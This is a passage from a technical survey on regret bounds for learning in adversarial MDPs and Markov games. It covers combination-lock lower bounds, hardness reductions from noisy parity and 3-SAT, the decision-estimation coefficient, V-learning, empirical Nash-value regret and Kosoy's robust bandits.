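A learner that saw the opponent's moves could open this lock quickly. In a good room, the opponent has to use a move whose outcome depends on the button pressed, and in a bad room it has to use one whose outcome does not. The opponent's next move therefore shows whether the learner's last press was correct. A wrong press spoils the rest of the episode but reveals a digit, so the learner knows the first 19 digits after at most 19 failures. It can find the last digit by comparing the rewards of the two remaining codes.

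Liu, Wang and Jin (2022), in *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents*, prove that in some games a learner who sees the opponent's moves can still have regret exponential in H, even if the opponent switches among only a few policies and the learner's regret is measured against only a few. The learner sees what the opponent did in the states that occurred, but to evaluate a different policy, it also needs to know what the opponent would have done in the states that policy would have reached.

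The learner can do better if it sees the opponent's whole policy after each episode. Once it knows the rules of the game, it can calculate what any other policy would have earned in that episode, so it can run Hedge over policies. For the lock with 2^39 policies, Hedge's regret bound over 10,000 episodes is 368. Liu, Wang and Jin prove that regret of order √K is still possible when the learner must discover the rules.

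This result requires a limited class of competing policies. A policy that may depend on the whole sequence of rooms so far must specify what to do after each of 2^20 − 1 possible sequences. Hedge's bound then rises to about 60,000, which is useless because regret over 10,000 episodes cannot exceed 10,000. Liu, Wang and Jin also achieve √K regret against a large class of policies if the opponent chooses from a small class of its own. They prove an exponential lower bound for the case where both classes are large, even when the learner sees every policy the opponent uses.

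### Enough data but too much computation

Hedge needs about 550 billion weights for the policies of the 20-step lock, and this number grows exponentially with the number of states. A second group of results concerns whether any efficient algorithm could replace Hedge.

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues connect the problem with *learning parity with noise*, in which each example consists of n bits and a label. The label indicates whether the number of 1s at certain secret positions is even or odd, but noise flips some of the labels. Linear algebra is enough to find the positions from little more than n noiseless examples, but the best known algorithm for noisy examples takes time exponential in n/log n. Cryptographers have designed encryption schemes that rely on this difficulty.

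The reduction turns each example into a road map with two lanes, a and b, and n junctions. The learner starts in lane a and can change lanes at a junction only if the corresponding bit is 1. If the label is y, finishing in lane a costs y and finishing in lane b costs 1 − y. A policy that changes lanes whenever it can at the junctions in some set S finishes in lane b exactly when the number of 1s at the positions in S is odd. Its cost is therefore 1 when the parity of the bits at those positions disagrees with the label and 0 when it agrees. For example, with the bits 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 and the set {1, 2, 5}, the policy changes lanes at junctions 1 and 5, cannot change at junction 2, and finishes in lane a. An efficient algorithm with low regret on changing maps would also predict noisy parities efficiently, which most experts believe is impossible.

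The learner has enough information here, since it sees the map before it chooses a route and all the losses afterwards. With 1,000 bits and a million rounds, Hedge run over all the sets S has an average regret of at most 0.019 per round, but it needs 2^1000 weights.

This proof requires the adversary to control both the maps and the costs. If the costs are random draws from a fixed distribution and the learner sees each map in advance, Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues show that an efficient algorithm has regret of order n³√T, where n is now the number of nodes on the map. This holds even against the best route in each round, a stronger benchmark than a fixed policy. Even-Dar and colleagues had earlier claimed a hardness result for changing transitions but retracted it. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues pointed out that its proof assumed the learner commits to a complete deterministic policy before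 seeing the state, whereas a learner only has to choose an action for the state it is in.

The parity reduction needs episodes with about as many steps as there are bits. Brown's *Learning in Multi-Player Stochastic Games* (2022) argues that three steps are enough if the adversary chooses the starting state, and four if it does not. The argument also relies on a weaker assumption, that no efficient randomised algorithm solves NP-complete problems.

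Brown starts from 3-SAT, the problem of finding values for true-or-false variables that satisfy a list of clauses such as "x or y or not z". Each variable is a state, and the learner's action there sets it to true or false. An episode visits the three variables of one clause in turn, and the learner receives a reward of 1 as soon as one of them has a value that satisfies the clause. If a policy gives each variable the same value at every step, its average reward is the share of clauses it satisfies. Even when some assignment satisfies every clause, finding one that satisfies noticeably more than 7/8 of them is NP-hard. An efficient learner with low regret could find such an assignment by playing many episodes with randomly chosen clauses.

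The printed proof has a gap because a policy may give a variable different values at different steps. Brown includes all six orders of the variables in each clause to prevent this from helping, but that isn't enough. For example, with five variables, the clauses can require any three to include at least one true and one false. No assignment satisfies all of these clauses, since at least three of the five variables must have the same value. But a policy that sets every variable to true at step 1 and false at step 2 earns the full reward on every clause, in every order.

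The theorem can still be proved with a modified construction that replaces each variable with three copies, one for each step, and adds clauses that require the copies to agree. With enough of these clauses, a policy gains nothing by giving the copies different values, so the best policy is again an ordinary assignment. The share of clauses that is hard to exceed is then above 7/8 but still a constant below 1, which is enough for the regret argument.

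With so few steps, the lock would be easy to open, because three binary digits allow only eight codes. For 100 variables and a million episodes, the bandit algorithm that keeps a weight for every policy has an average regret of at most 0.06 per episode, but it would need 2^300 weights.

Bai, Jin and Yu (2020), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play*, show that finding the best response can be computationally hard even if the opponent uses the same policy in every episode. If that policy depends only on the current state and step, the learner faces an ordinary MDP and can find the best response efficiently. If the opponent's moves can depend on what happened earlier in the episode, its policy can encode a noisy parity. Finding the best response is then as hard as learning parity with noise, even in a game with two states and two actions for each player. Bai and colleagues also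 show that achieving sublinear regret is as hard against an oblivious opponent that uses a memoryless policy within each episode but changes it between episodes. They credit this second result to earlier work by Radanovic and colleagues.

These results rule out a standard way of computing equilibria. If two learners with sublinear regret play each other in a zero-sum game, their average play approaches a *Nash equilibrium*, in which neither can gain by changing policy alone. In Markov games, no efficient algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret against every opponent unless learning parity with noise is easy.

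Equilibria can still be easy to find when one designer controls both players. Bai and colleagues give an efficient method that finds policies within ε of equilibrium in about H⁶S(A + B)/ε² episodes, up to logarithmic factors, where S is the number of states and A and B are the players' numbers of actions. Brown finds a *correlated equilibrium*, in which the players follow coordinated recommendations, when all players run the same algorithm. The algorithm's running time is exponential in the number of steps but not in the number of players. A worst-case opponent is therefore a poor model of another copy of the learner's own algorithm.

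### Averages of environments

*On the Complexity of Adversarial Decision Making* (Foster, Rakhlin, Sekhari and Sridharan, 2022) gives a common explanation for the statistical results. In its framework, a *model* specifies, for each policy, the probabilities of everything the learner might see in an episode, including the reward. The adversary may pick a different model from a set 𝓜 for each episode.

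Suppose the adversary draws a model from the same distribution before every episode. The learner does not see the draw, so it cannot distinguish this adversary from a fixed environment that behaves like the average of the models. Learning against the adversary is therefore at least as hard as learning in any such average. The set of these averages is the *convex hull* of 𝓜, written co(𝓜).

An average of bandit problems is itself a bandit problem. If an action yields a reward with probability 0.2 in one model and 0.6 in another, it yields a reward with probability 0.4 in an equal mixture of the two. A class that contains all bandit problems of this kind is therefore already convex.

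A mixture of MDPs, however, may not be an MDP with the same states. Suppose a machine's spare parts are good in half of all weeks, when every repair works, and defective in the other half, when every repair fails. A repair then works half the time on average. In an MDP where each repair works with probability 0.5, two repairs in a row both fail with probability 1/4. In the mixture, two repairs in the same week both fail with probability 1/2, because if Monday's repair fails, the parts are defective and Tuesday's will fail too. The state "worn" does not record whether the parts are defective, so the mixture is not an MDP with the same states. The combination lock, averaged over the coin tosses, is another such mixture.

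Foster and his coauthors measure difficulty with the *decision-estimation coefficient*. Let f_M(π) be the expected reward of policy π under model M, and let π_M be the best policy for M. Given a reference model M̄, which serves as the learner's current estimate, the learner chooses a probability distribution p over policies. The coefficient is

dec_γ(𝓜) = max over M̄ · min over p · max over M in 𝓜 of E[ f_M(π_M) − f_M(π) − γ D²(M(π), M̄(π)) ]

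where the policy π is drawn from p and each dot simply separates one optimisation from the next. D² is the squared Hellinger distance, which measures how different the learner's observations would be under the two models. The first two terms are the regret if M is the true model, and the last is a credit for information that would reveal the estimate to be wrong. The number γ sets the value of that information. The coefficient is small if the learner can always find policies that either earn nearly the best reward or quickly expose the error in its estimate.

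For an adversary that may change models, the regret over K episodes is at most of order

K · dec_γ(co(𝓜)) + γ ln|Π|

for the best choice of γ. A lower bound in terms of nearly the same coefficient shows that no algorithm can avoid this dependence. If the environment stays fixed, the coefficient of 𝓜 itself determines the difficulty instead. An adversary therefore makes learning much harder only if averaging creates models that are much harder to learn.

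For a bandit problem with N actions, the coefficient is of order N/γ. The best γ is then about √(KN/ln N), and the regret bound is of order √(KN ln N), the same as for Exp3.

The coefficient of the lock can be bounded by hand. Let the reference model have random rooms and a final reward of 1 with probability 1/4, whatever the learner does. For each code, there is an average model that differs from the reference only by raising this probability to 1/2 when the learner follows the code. However the learner chooses its policies, it follows some code with probability at most 2^(−H). If that code is the right one, the expected regret is at least 0.25(1 − 2^(−H)). The squared Hellinger distance between the two reward distributions is 0.068, but the learner has almost no chance of observing the difference. The coefficient is therefore at least

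0.25(1 − 2^(−H)) − 0.068γ · 2^(−H)

For H = 20, this stays above 0.125 until γ reaches about 1.9 million. The first term of the regret bound is at least K/8 at smaller values of γ, and the second term is in the millions at larger values, so no choice of γ gives a useful bound for 10,000 episodes.

The theory covers only how much data a learner needs. The general algorithm solves a minimax problem over policies and models in every episode, which can take exponential time. A small coefficient therefore does not make problems such as noisy parity computationally easy.

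### Restrictions that make learning possible

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues' √T-regret algorithm for changing transitions avoids both kinds of difficulty because the learner sees the transition probabilities after each round and competes only with a small class of policies, Π. The learner must also switch policies only rarely, because play continues without resets.

After each round, the algorithm keeps its current policy with probability equal to the factor by which that policy's weight has just shrunk, and otherwise draws a new policy in proportion to the weights. It therefore always keeps a policy that had no loss in the last round. In each round, it has the same overall probability of choosing each policy as a version of Hedge that redraws every round, but it switches with probability at most √(ln|Π|/T). With four policies and a million rounds, it makes at most about 1,200 switches on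 average.

If every policy mixes, with a mixing time of at most τ, under every transition model the adversary can use, the effects of an old policy fade before the learner has made many more switches. The expected regret is then at most

(4 + 2τ²)√(T ln|Π|) + ln|Π|

This bound does not depend on the number of states, which may be infinite. In the machine example, the adversary could change the success rate of repairs every day, provided the rate never exceeded 0.9. Then τ is about 9.5. With the four deterministic policies, the bound is about 0.22 per day after a million days and takes about 470 million days to fall to 0.01.

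When transitions change during continuing play, the best fixed policy may need to randomise, so competing only with deterministic policies can be restrictive. If the learner competes with all policies in a finite MDP with |X| states and A actions, Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues obtain regret of order τ²√(TA|X| ln(AT)), but the number of weights is then exponential in A|X|.

They also give an efficient algorithm for episodes in which the adversary chooses from a small set of road maps. The learner sees each map only after its journey, but the route it has taken so far rules out some of the earlier maps. At each point, the algorithm applies Hedge using only the past episodes whose maps are consistent with that route. Its regret grows as the number of different maps times √T, up to logarithmic factors. Over a million episodes, this is useful only if there are far fewer than 1,000 maps. The parity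 reduction uses a number of maps proportional to T, and the cases with between √T and T maps remain open.

Another restriction lets the adversary change only the rewards. Liu, Wei and Zimmert call this a *hybrid* environment and adapt the decision-estimation coefficient to it. The adversary can still mix reward functions but not transition models, which it mixes in the lock to hide information. If the adapted coefficient is of order d/γ, where d measures the complexity of the problem, regret is of order √(dK), up to logarithms of the numbers of models and policies.

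The adversary may also change the transitions by a limited amount. Jin, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *No-Regret Online Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Losses and Transitions*, measure these changes by

C = min over P of Σ_k Σ_h max over s, a of ‖P_k(· | s, a) − P(· | s, a)‖₁

Here P_k is the transition model in episode k, and P is the fixed model closest to all of them. At each step h, the formula sums the absolute differences between the next-state probabilities under P_k and P, and takes the largest sum over the states and actions available at that step. The regret is of order √K + C, ignoring logarithms and factors that depend on the size of the MDP. The first version of the algorithm must know C in advance, but the second does not. Both allow adversarial losses.

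Suppose a two-day episode begins each week with a worn machine, and repairs normally work with probability 0.9. In 50 of 10,000 weeks, a bad batch of parts makes every repair fail. In each of those weeks, the probability of success falls by 0.9 and the probability of failure rises by 0.9, which adds 1.8 to C. The total is at most 90, close to √K = 100. In the 20-step lock, the random rooms make C about 200,000 or more over the same number of episodes, so the bound is useless.

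Regret must grow to some extent with C. An adversary could use the lock for the first 10,000 episodes and then switch permanently to fixed transitions and a reward that is the same for every policy. C would stop growing at no more than 400,000, but the learner could never make up the regret of at least 2,476 from those episodes.

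## Positive proofs for a weaker benchmark: the value the learner can guarantee

A learner fails on the combination lock only because its benchmark is a policy that happens to match the secret code. A hostile opponent could have limited any policy's chance of a reward to 1/4, so no policy can guarantee more than that. A learner that aims only for this guarantee can press buttons at random.

Value regret uses this more modest benchmark. Let V(μ, ν) be the learner's expected reward in one episode of a Markov game when it follows policy μ and the opponent follows ν. The *value* of the game is

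V* = max over μ · min over ν of V(μ, ν)

This is the most that a learner could guarantee if it knew the rules of the game but not the opponent's policy. If the players use μ_k and ν_k in episode k, value regret over K episodes is

K V* − Σ_k V(μ_k, ν_k)

A policy that achieves the maximum earns at least V* per episode against every opponent, including one that adapts to it. The best fixed policy in hindsight earns at least as much, whether it is evaluated against what the opponent actually played or against how the opponent would have responded to it. Value regret therefore never exceeds external regret or policy regret, and it can be much smaller than either.

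Rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, shows what the learner gives up under the weaker benchmark. Picking each move with probability 1/3 earns 0 on average against any opponent, and no strategy can guarantee more, so V* = 0. Suppose the opponent plays rock in all of 10,000 rounds. A learner that picks at random throughout has no value regret, although always playing paper would have earned 10,000. Hedge would earn at least about 9,850, so the weaker benchmark is unnecessary in a game without states.

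The benchmark also leaves out gains from cooperation that the learner could have obtained but could not guarantee. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player can guarantee at most 1 per round, by defecting. Constant defection against tit-for-tat earns 104 over 100 rounds, so its value regret is −4, even though constant cooperation would have earned 300.

### Learning when the opponent's moves are hidden

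R-max (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) was an early algorithm for this benchmark. The learner starts with a model in which every action in every state yields the largest possible reward. It plays the best policy for its current model and corrects the model as it observes the results. It either earns about as much as the model predicts or finds an error in the model. R-max achieves a near-optimal average reward in polynomial time, and it covers zero-sum Markov games as well as MDPs.

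Tian and colleagues point out that R-max has no general regret guarantee and that the learner must see the opponent's actions. A learner that can't see them cannot learn the rules of the game, however long it plays. In the machine example, an owner who finds the machine worn the morning after a repair can't tell whether the repair failed or the night operator undid it. Even when the learner sees the actions, earlier regret bounds grew with the number of actions the opponent has, and five opponents with four actions each have 1,024 joint actions.

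Tian and colleagues avoid both problems with *V-learning*, which estimates the value of each state without trying to learn the effect of the opponent's actions. For each state, the learner keeps an estimate V(s), which starts at the maximum possible reward, H, and a separate bandit algorithm similar to Exp3. At each step of an episode, the learner does the following:

1. It draws an action from the probabilities of the current state's bandit algorithm, then sees the reward r and the next state s′.
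2. It moves V(s) part of the way towards r + V(s′) + β, where β is a bonus that shrinks as 1/√t with the number of visits t.
3. It gives r + V(s′) to the bandit algorithm as the payoff of the chosen action, and the bandit algorithm updates its probabilities.

The hidden opponent makes the payoffs in step 3 vary arbitrarily, which Exp3 can handle. In each state s, the bandit algorithm earns nearly as much as any fixed mix of actions would have earned against the opponent's moves there. One such mix guarantees the state's true value. So if the estimates for later states are not too low, the payoffs in s average at least its true value minus the bandit algorithm's regret. The bonus makes up for that regret, so V(s) isn't too low either. By induction backward from the last step, all the estimates are at or above the true values with high probability.

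The remaining task is to show that the learner earns about as much as its estimates predict. The weight of a new observation in step 2 is

(GH + 1) / (GH + t)

where G ≥ 1 is a number that the designer picks. An ordinary average would use 1/t. With 10 steps per episode, the 1,000th visit gets a weight of 0.1% in an ordinary average, 1.1% with G = 1, and about 4.5% with G = 4.6. Tian and colleagues prove that, up to logarithms and a term that does not grow with K, value regret is at most of order

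√(GH⁵SAK) + KH/G

where S is the largest number of states at any one step and A is the number of the learner's actions. A large G makes the estimates noisier, which increases the first term. The second term comes from old observations that no longer match the opponent's behaviour. With G = 1, which Bai and colleagues used for self-play, this term is linear in K. Self-play avoids the problem because the designer controls both players, so the proof can use the symmetry between them. The best choice of G gives

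H²(SA)^(1/3) K^(2/3)

for large K. The number of opponents and their actions does not appear in the bound, so it holds even if several opponents collude.

For 10 steps, five states per step and two actions, this is about 2.2 per episode after a million episodes and about 0.22 after a billion, ignoring constants and logarithms. The maximum reward per episode is 10.

V-learning often does better than its benchmark. The proof limits the gap between the learner's reward and its own estimates, and those estimates stay well above the true values if the opponent plays badly. In rock-paper-scissors, V-learning is a single bandit algorithm, so it learns to play paper against an opponent who always plays rock. The benchmark is too weak to reflect this gain.

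### A benchmark that depends on what the opponent did

Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games*, proposed a stronger benchmark in February 2026. They compute the value of a restricted game, in which the opponent may use in each state only the move probabilities that it used there in one of the K episodes. Working back from the last step, the *empirical Nash value* of a state is

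V_emp(s) = max over x · min over ν in {ν_1(s), …, ν_K(s)} of E[ r + V_emp(s′) ]

where x is the learner's mix of actions and ν_k(s) is the opponent's mix in episode k. *Empirical Nash-value regret* compares the learner's reward with this value. The restriction can only help the learner, so the benchmark is at least as high as V*. If the opponent never changes its policy, the learner faces an ordinary MDP, and the new measure is the same as external regret.

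The table gives the benchmarks per round for 10,000 rounds of rock-paper-scissors.

| Opponent's play | Value | Empirical Nash value | Best fixed action in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always rock | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Half rock, half paper | 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Rock, with one round of paper | 0 | 1/3 | 0.9999 |
| Rock, with one round each of paper and scissors | 0 | 0 | 0.9997 |

If the opponent has used only rock and paper, the learner can guarantee 1/3 by playing paper two-thirds of the time and scissors the rest. The last two rows show a weakness of the benchmark. It depends on which moves the opponent used but not on how often, so two unusual rounds in 10,000 erase the improvement over the ordinary value.

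The algorithm is a version of V-learning that divides the visits to each state into epochs. Each epoch is longer than the last by a factor of 1 + η, and the state's bandit algorithm starts afresh in every epoch. The regret is at most of order ηC + √(K/η), ignoring logarithms and the size of the game, where C measures how much the opponent's policies vary. Since C is unknown, Liu and colleagues add a procedure that restarts the algorithm when the opponent seems to have changed. The regret is then at most of order

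min( √K + (CK)^(1/3), √(LK) )

where L is the number of times the opponent switches policy. Against a fixed opponent, C is 0 and external regret grows as √K. Tian and colleagues had asked whether V-learning could achieve this. In the worst case, C is of order K and the rate is again K^(2/3).

### Why learning state by state stalls at K^(2/3)

*Near-Optimal √K-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games*, a second paper by the same four researchers (Liu, Luo and colleagues, November 2026), explains why this rate is hard to improve with V-learning. It describes a two-step game in which every episode passes through a state s at step 2, where the learner has only one action. Suppose s yields a reward of 1 in the first 990,000 episodes and 0 in the last 10,000. If V(s) is the average reward so far, it is still 0.99 at the end. The bandit algorithm at step 1 uses V(s) as part of its payoffs,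 so in the last 10,000 episodes it counts a total reward of about 9,950 from s, although the learner received nothing there.

Giving more weight to recent episodes shortens the delay but leaves fewer observations to average. If the learner relies on about the last W visits, it can lose about W in reward when the opponent's behaviour changes. It also loses about K/√W over a game of K episodes, because it has to relearn its decisions from only W noisy observations at a time. The two losses are equal at W = K^(2/3). In a game of a million episodes, this is 10,000 visits, and each loss is about 10,000.

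Liu and colleagues use this trade-off to prove a lower bound of order K^(2/3) on the regret of epoch V-learning with a fixed η. The bound holds in a two-step game of constant size, against an oblivious opponent that changes its policy at most once. The February algorithm with restarts has regret of order √K against this opponent, because L is at most 1. The bound therefore doesn't prove that every method based on separate estimates for each state must have regret of at least order K^(2/3), although none has achieved a lower order against opponents that keep changing.

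The November algorithm avoids the delay by using estimates that never change. It starts with a long list of tables, each of which assigns a possible value to every state after step 1, and it learns which tables to trust. Written in terms of rewards, the score of a table v at each step is

r + v(s′) − v(s)

where v(s) counts as 0 for the starting state. A table with a negative score has predicted too much. Suppose the table holds the true values and the learner plays the policy that guarantees them. The expected score is then at least V* at step 1 and at least 0 at every later step, whatever the opponent does. A change in the opponent's behaviour cannot make this table's predictions out of date, because the true values are guarantees against every opponent.

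The learner runs a method similar to Hedge over pairs of tables and actions, so its total score is close to that of the true table. This helps only if the learner's total score doesn't exceed its real reward. If the learner used one table throughout an episode, the predictions would cancel from one step to the next and leave exactly the real reward. But the learner may switch tables between steps. Suppose the table it uses at step 3 predicts a future reward of 5 from the next state, and the table it uses at step 4 predicts 3 from that same state. The score at step 3 includes the 5, but the score at step 4 subtracts only 3, so the total overstates the reward by 2.

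Always switching to the table with the highest prediction for the current state would prevent this. However, the learner may have given that table a tiny weight, and its estimates would then be as wild as Exp3's estimates for rarely played actions. The algorithm therefore chooses a separate mix of tables for each state by solving a minimax problem that balances the two dangers for every possible set of transition probabilities. Liu and colleagues prove that empirical Nash-value regret is at most of order

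H^(3/2) S √(AK)

up to logarithms, where S now counts the states over all steps. This holds with high probability, even if the opponent sees the learner's policy before choosing its own. The dependence on K and A is the best possible, because ordinary MDPs already have a lower bound of H√(SAK).

In the earlier example, which has 50 states in total, the new bound and V-learning's bound are both about 2.2 per episode after a million episodes. After a billion episodes, the better rate brings the new bound down to 0.07, compared with 0.22 for V-learning. But the new algorithm would need about 10^298 tables for this example, so nobody could run it, whereas V-learning needs only a few numbers per state. It is not known whether an efficient algorithm can achieve order √K. Liu and colleagues disclose that GPT-6 materially influenced both the algorithm and the proofs.

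### Hypotheses that describe part of the environment

The value of a Markov game is what the learner can guarantee against an opponent that may do anything the rules allow. A learner that knows more about its environment can aim for a better guarantee. In *robust bandits*, which Kosoy introduced as imprecise bandits, each hypothesis assigns every action a credal set, which is the set of probability distributions over outcomes that the environment may use when the learner takes that action.

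The adversary first picks a true hypothesis h from a list that the learner knows. In each round, the learner picks an action x, the adversary picks any distribution in the set h(x), and the learner sees an outcome y drawn from it. The reward r(x, y) is a known function of both. The value of the hypothesis is

V_h = max over x · min over P in h(x) of E_P[ r(x, y) ]

and regret is T V_h minus the learner's expected total reward. The adversary may change its choice from round to round and react to everything that has happened. The credal sets themselves stay the same.

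Kosoy's main example is a city with two intersections. Residents drive through one to the beach and through the other to the cinema, and a third road crosses both routes. Each day, the learner sets how long the lights stay red and green. It assumes that the average numbers of leisure trips and crossing trips are constant but does not know them. It makes no assumption about the split between beach and cinema, which can depend on the weather, the films showing and even the lights. Each hypothesis is therefore a pair of averages, and its credal sets contain every pattern of traffic with those averages.

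Suppose there are 800 leisure trips and 400 crossing trips a day, each cycle of the lights lasts two minutes, and no light may last less than 30 seconds. If every light lasts one minute, drivers wait a total of 400 minutes, however the residents divide between the beach and the cinema. Lights tuned for a day when everyone goes to the beach would reduce the total to 292 minutes on such a day, but raise it to 653 if everyone went to the cinema. The value of the true hypothesis is therefore a total wait of 400 minutes, which the learner has to approach without knowing the two averages in advance.

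An algorithm that assumes independent draws would be unreliable here because the split changes unpredictably. Exp3 does not apply directly either, because there are infinitely many possible settings and a small change in the lights might change traffic a lot. Kosoy proves a regret bound of order √T for this example, up to logarithmic factors. Her general bound covers hypotheses that restrict the outcome probabilities by linear equations. She describes the weaker benchmark as the drawback of making so few assumptions.

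### Estimating with partial hypotheses

Appel and Kosoy extend the theory from bandits to general decision problems by adapting the decision-estimation coefficient, which balances a learner's immediate regret against the information it gains. They first need a way to measure how far an estimate is from a hypothesis that allows many distributions. For two credal sets Ψ and Φ, they define the *asymmetric distance*

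D(Ψ → Φ) = max over μ in Ψ · min over ν in Φ of D(μ, ν)

where D is the Hellinger distance. It is zero when Φ contains all of Ψ. Suppose the learner's estimate is that an urn of 100 balls has exactly 60 red ones, and a hypothesis allows anything from 40 to 60. The distance from the estimate to the hypothesis is 0, since the hypothesis allows an urn with 60. In the other direction, the squared distance is 0.02, because the urn might have 40. This asymmetry reflects what data can show. Draws from an urn with 60 red balls never count against the wider hypothesis, but draws from an urn with 40 soon count against the estimate of 60.

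Now let M̄ be the learner's current estimate, f_M̄(a) the reward it predicts for action a, and V_M the value of hypothesis M. The *fuzzy decision-estimation coefficient* is

dec_ε(M̄) = min over p · max over w of E[ V_M − f_M̄(a) ], subject to E[ D²(M̄(a) → M(a)) ] ≤ ε²

The learner chooses p, a probability distribution over actions. An imaginary opponent then assigns the hypotheses weights w that add up to at most 1. Both expectations are sums over the hypotheses and actions, weighted by w and p. The opponent favors hypotheses with high values, but the constraint limits how easily the learner's actions could distinguish them from its estimate.

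For example, suppose that a safe option pays 0.5 and a bet pays 1 with an unknown probability, which the learner estimates at 0.5. One hypothesis puts this probability between 0.4 and 0.6, and another puts it at 0.7 or more. If the learner always takes the safe option, it gets no information, so the opponent can give the second hypothesis a weight of 1, and the result is 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2. If the learner always bets, the squared distance to the second hypothesis is 0.021. With ε² = 0.001, the opponent can then give that hypothesis a weight of only 0.047, which reduces the result to 0.0095. The learner should therefore bet, since both options have the same estimated payoff.

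An earlier version of the coefficient would have excluded the second hypothesis for being too far from the estimate. Appel and Kosoy found that this left them with no guarantee if that hypothesis was true. The fuzzy version instead reduces the hypothesis's weight.

The learner's estimates must be close to the true hypothesis and must not predict more reward than the learner receives. With ordinary probabilistic models, the first requirement implies the second. The implication can fail when the hypothesis only sets a lower bound on the reward. Suppose the true hypothesis is that an action gives a reward of at least 0.7, the actual reward is 0.8, and the learner keeps predicting 0.9. The prediction is consistent with the hypothesis but exceeds the reward by 0.1 in every round.

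Appel and Kosoy meet both requirements with an algorithm that works like a prediction market. Each hypothesis corresponds to a bettor, and the market's odds are the learner's estimate. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. The bettor for a true hypothesis profits whenever the odds are far from that hypothesis, but its wealth can never exceed the total, which limits the total error. With 1,000 hypotheses and a 1% chance of failure, this limit is about 12, measured in squared distance, no matter how long the game lasts. An extra bettor profits whenever the odds overestimate the reward, which limits the total overestimate to order √T.

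Combining these estimates with the coefficient gives a regret bound. If the coefficient shrinks in proportion to ε, regret is of order √T, up to logarithms. If it shrinks more slowly than every power of ε, no algorithm can achieve regret of order T^q for any q below 1. The theory is less exact between these cases. For example, when the coefficient shrinks as √ε, the upper bound on regret is of order T^(3/4), but the lower bound is only of order √T. For robust bandits with linear constraints, Appel and Kosoy improve Kosoy's bound by replacing the square of the dimension with the dimension itself.

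The method also applies to robust MDPs. Planners in robust control know the sets of possible transition probabilities, but here the learner has to discover them. In the machine example, the hypotheses might be "repairs always succeed with probability at least 0.5", "at least 0.6" and so on. If the true rate varies from day to day but never falls below 0.8, the learner must eventually do about as well as an owner who knows that limit from the start.

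There are infinitely many robust MDPs, so Appel and Kosoy use simpler hypotheses that restrict only one action in each state. For that action, the expected reward plus some function of the next state must be at least a certain number. Every robust MDP has a substitute of this kind that is true whenever the original is, and low regret against the substitute implies low regret against the original. Like the tables in the November algorithm, these hypotheses describe guarantees instead of the opponent. If the total reward in an episode is, roughly, at most 1, regret over T episodes is at most of order

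H√(S³AT)

up to logarithms, where S is again the number of states at one step. The algorithm is not computationally efficient.

Appel and Kosoy compare their √K rate favourably with the T^(2/3) rate of Tian and colleagues, but Liu and colleagues object that the benchmarks differ. In a robust MDP, the adversary picks the outcome after seeing the learner's action. Under this rule, the opponent would always win at rock-paper-scissors and the value would be −1, so a learner that lost every round would have no regret. Appel and Kosoy's theorem covers a stronger adversary, but it does not establish the √K rate for games where both players move simultaneously.

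### When the computation is feasible

Kosoy and Pathak find a class of robust bandits in which a polynomial-time learner has regret of order √T, up to logarithmic factors. Actions and outcomes are points in two possibly high-dimensional balls, and the reward is linear in both. Each hypothesis is a set of linear equations relating the action to the average outcome. The learner must find out which combinations of action and outcome the equations allow.

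A simple version of their learner records what the adversary has done as an ellipsoid in the space of these combinations. It repeats one action throughout each block of n rounds. If some action has no outcome inside the ellipsoid, it tries that action. Otherwise, it chooses the action whose worst outcome inside the ellipsoid gives the highest reward. At the end of the block, it averages the outcomes. If the average lies inside the ellipsoid, the learner has earned at least this worst-case reward. If not, it stretches the ellipsoid to include the average.

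In effect, the learner assumes that the adversary can do only what it has already done. The learner doesn't need to discover options that the adversary never uses. Each time the assumption fails, the learner can lose a block of n rounds, but the ellipsoid's volume also grows by at least a constant factor, so there are only about ln n failures. The average of n noisy outcomes has an error of about 1/√n, which adds about T/√n to the regret over the game. Setting n to T^(2/3) balances this against the regret from the failures, so total regret is of order T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors.

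The faster learner doesn't wait for the end of a block of fixed length. It scores each action by

min over y of [ r(x, y) + λ p(x, y) ]

where p(x, y) measures how unfamiliar an outcome is and λ is about √T. It plays the action with the highest score and stops as soon as the number of rounds in the block times p for the average outcome reaches 1. If p is 0.1, the block ends after 10 rounds, but if p is 0.0001, it can last for 10,000. A block of n rounds costs at most about λ + n/λ, and there are only about ln T blocks, so the total is of order √T, up to logarithms. Kosoy and Pathak report that GPT-6 Astra found this improvement over their T^(2/3) result.

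Choosing the best action is a maximisation with a minimisation inside it. Convex duality turns the inner problem into another maximisation, and a known algorithm solves the combined problem in polynomial time. The theorem also excludes cases where the allowed outcomes barely touch the edge of the outcome ball. If a line passes 0.995 from the centre of a disc of radius 1, the segment inside the disc extends 0.1 to either side of its midpoint. Moving the line outwards by 0.005 shrinks that segment to a point. A tiny error in the estimated equations could therefore change the worst outcome by 20 times as much.

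Small changes to the problem make it NP-hard:

- The outcomes form a simplex, the higher-dimensional version of a triangle, instead of a ball.
- The actions form a general polytope instead of a ball. (A simplex of actions is easy, because the learner can run Exp3 on its corners.)
- The constraints contain products of the action, the outcome and the unknown parameters.

In all three cases, finding the best action is hard even if the learner already knows the true hypothesis. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a problem where finding the best action for a known hypothesis is easy but learning is still hard. The simplex case is especially inconvenient because the probability distributions over any finite set of outcomes form a simplex. The efficient algorithm also doesn't cover Kosoy's traffic example, where the outcomes form a cube and the reward is not linear in the settings of the lights. These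 hardness results concern problems with many dimensions, so a city with two intersections may still be manageable.

### Is a guarantee enough?

A learner with low value regret must earn about as much as the best guarantee among its true hypotheses, as with the bets on urn II. This is Appel and Kosoy's reply to the objection that such a learner could ignore an opponent's mistakes forever. In rock-paper-scissors, the list of hypotheses could include "the opponent uses only rock", "only rock or paper" and so on for each set of moves. To keep the order of play right, the learner's choice in each round is a mix of moves, which the adversary sees before the learner draws from it. Against an opponent who always plays rock, the first hypothesis is true and has a value of 1, so the learner must eventually play paper almost all the time. With this list, the best guarantee equals the empirical Nash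 value in the table above.

The reply has the same weakness as that benchmark. A hypothesis must hold in every round, so a single round of paper makes "only rock" false and lowers the best guarantee to 1/3 a round. Low external regret would still require the learner to earn almost 1 a round.

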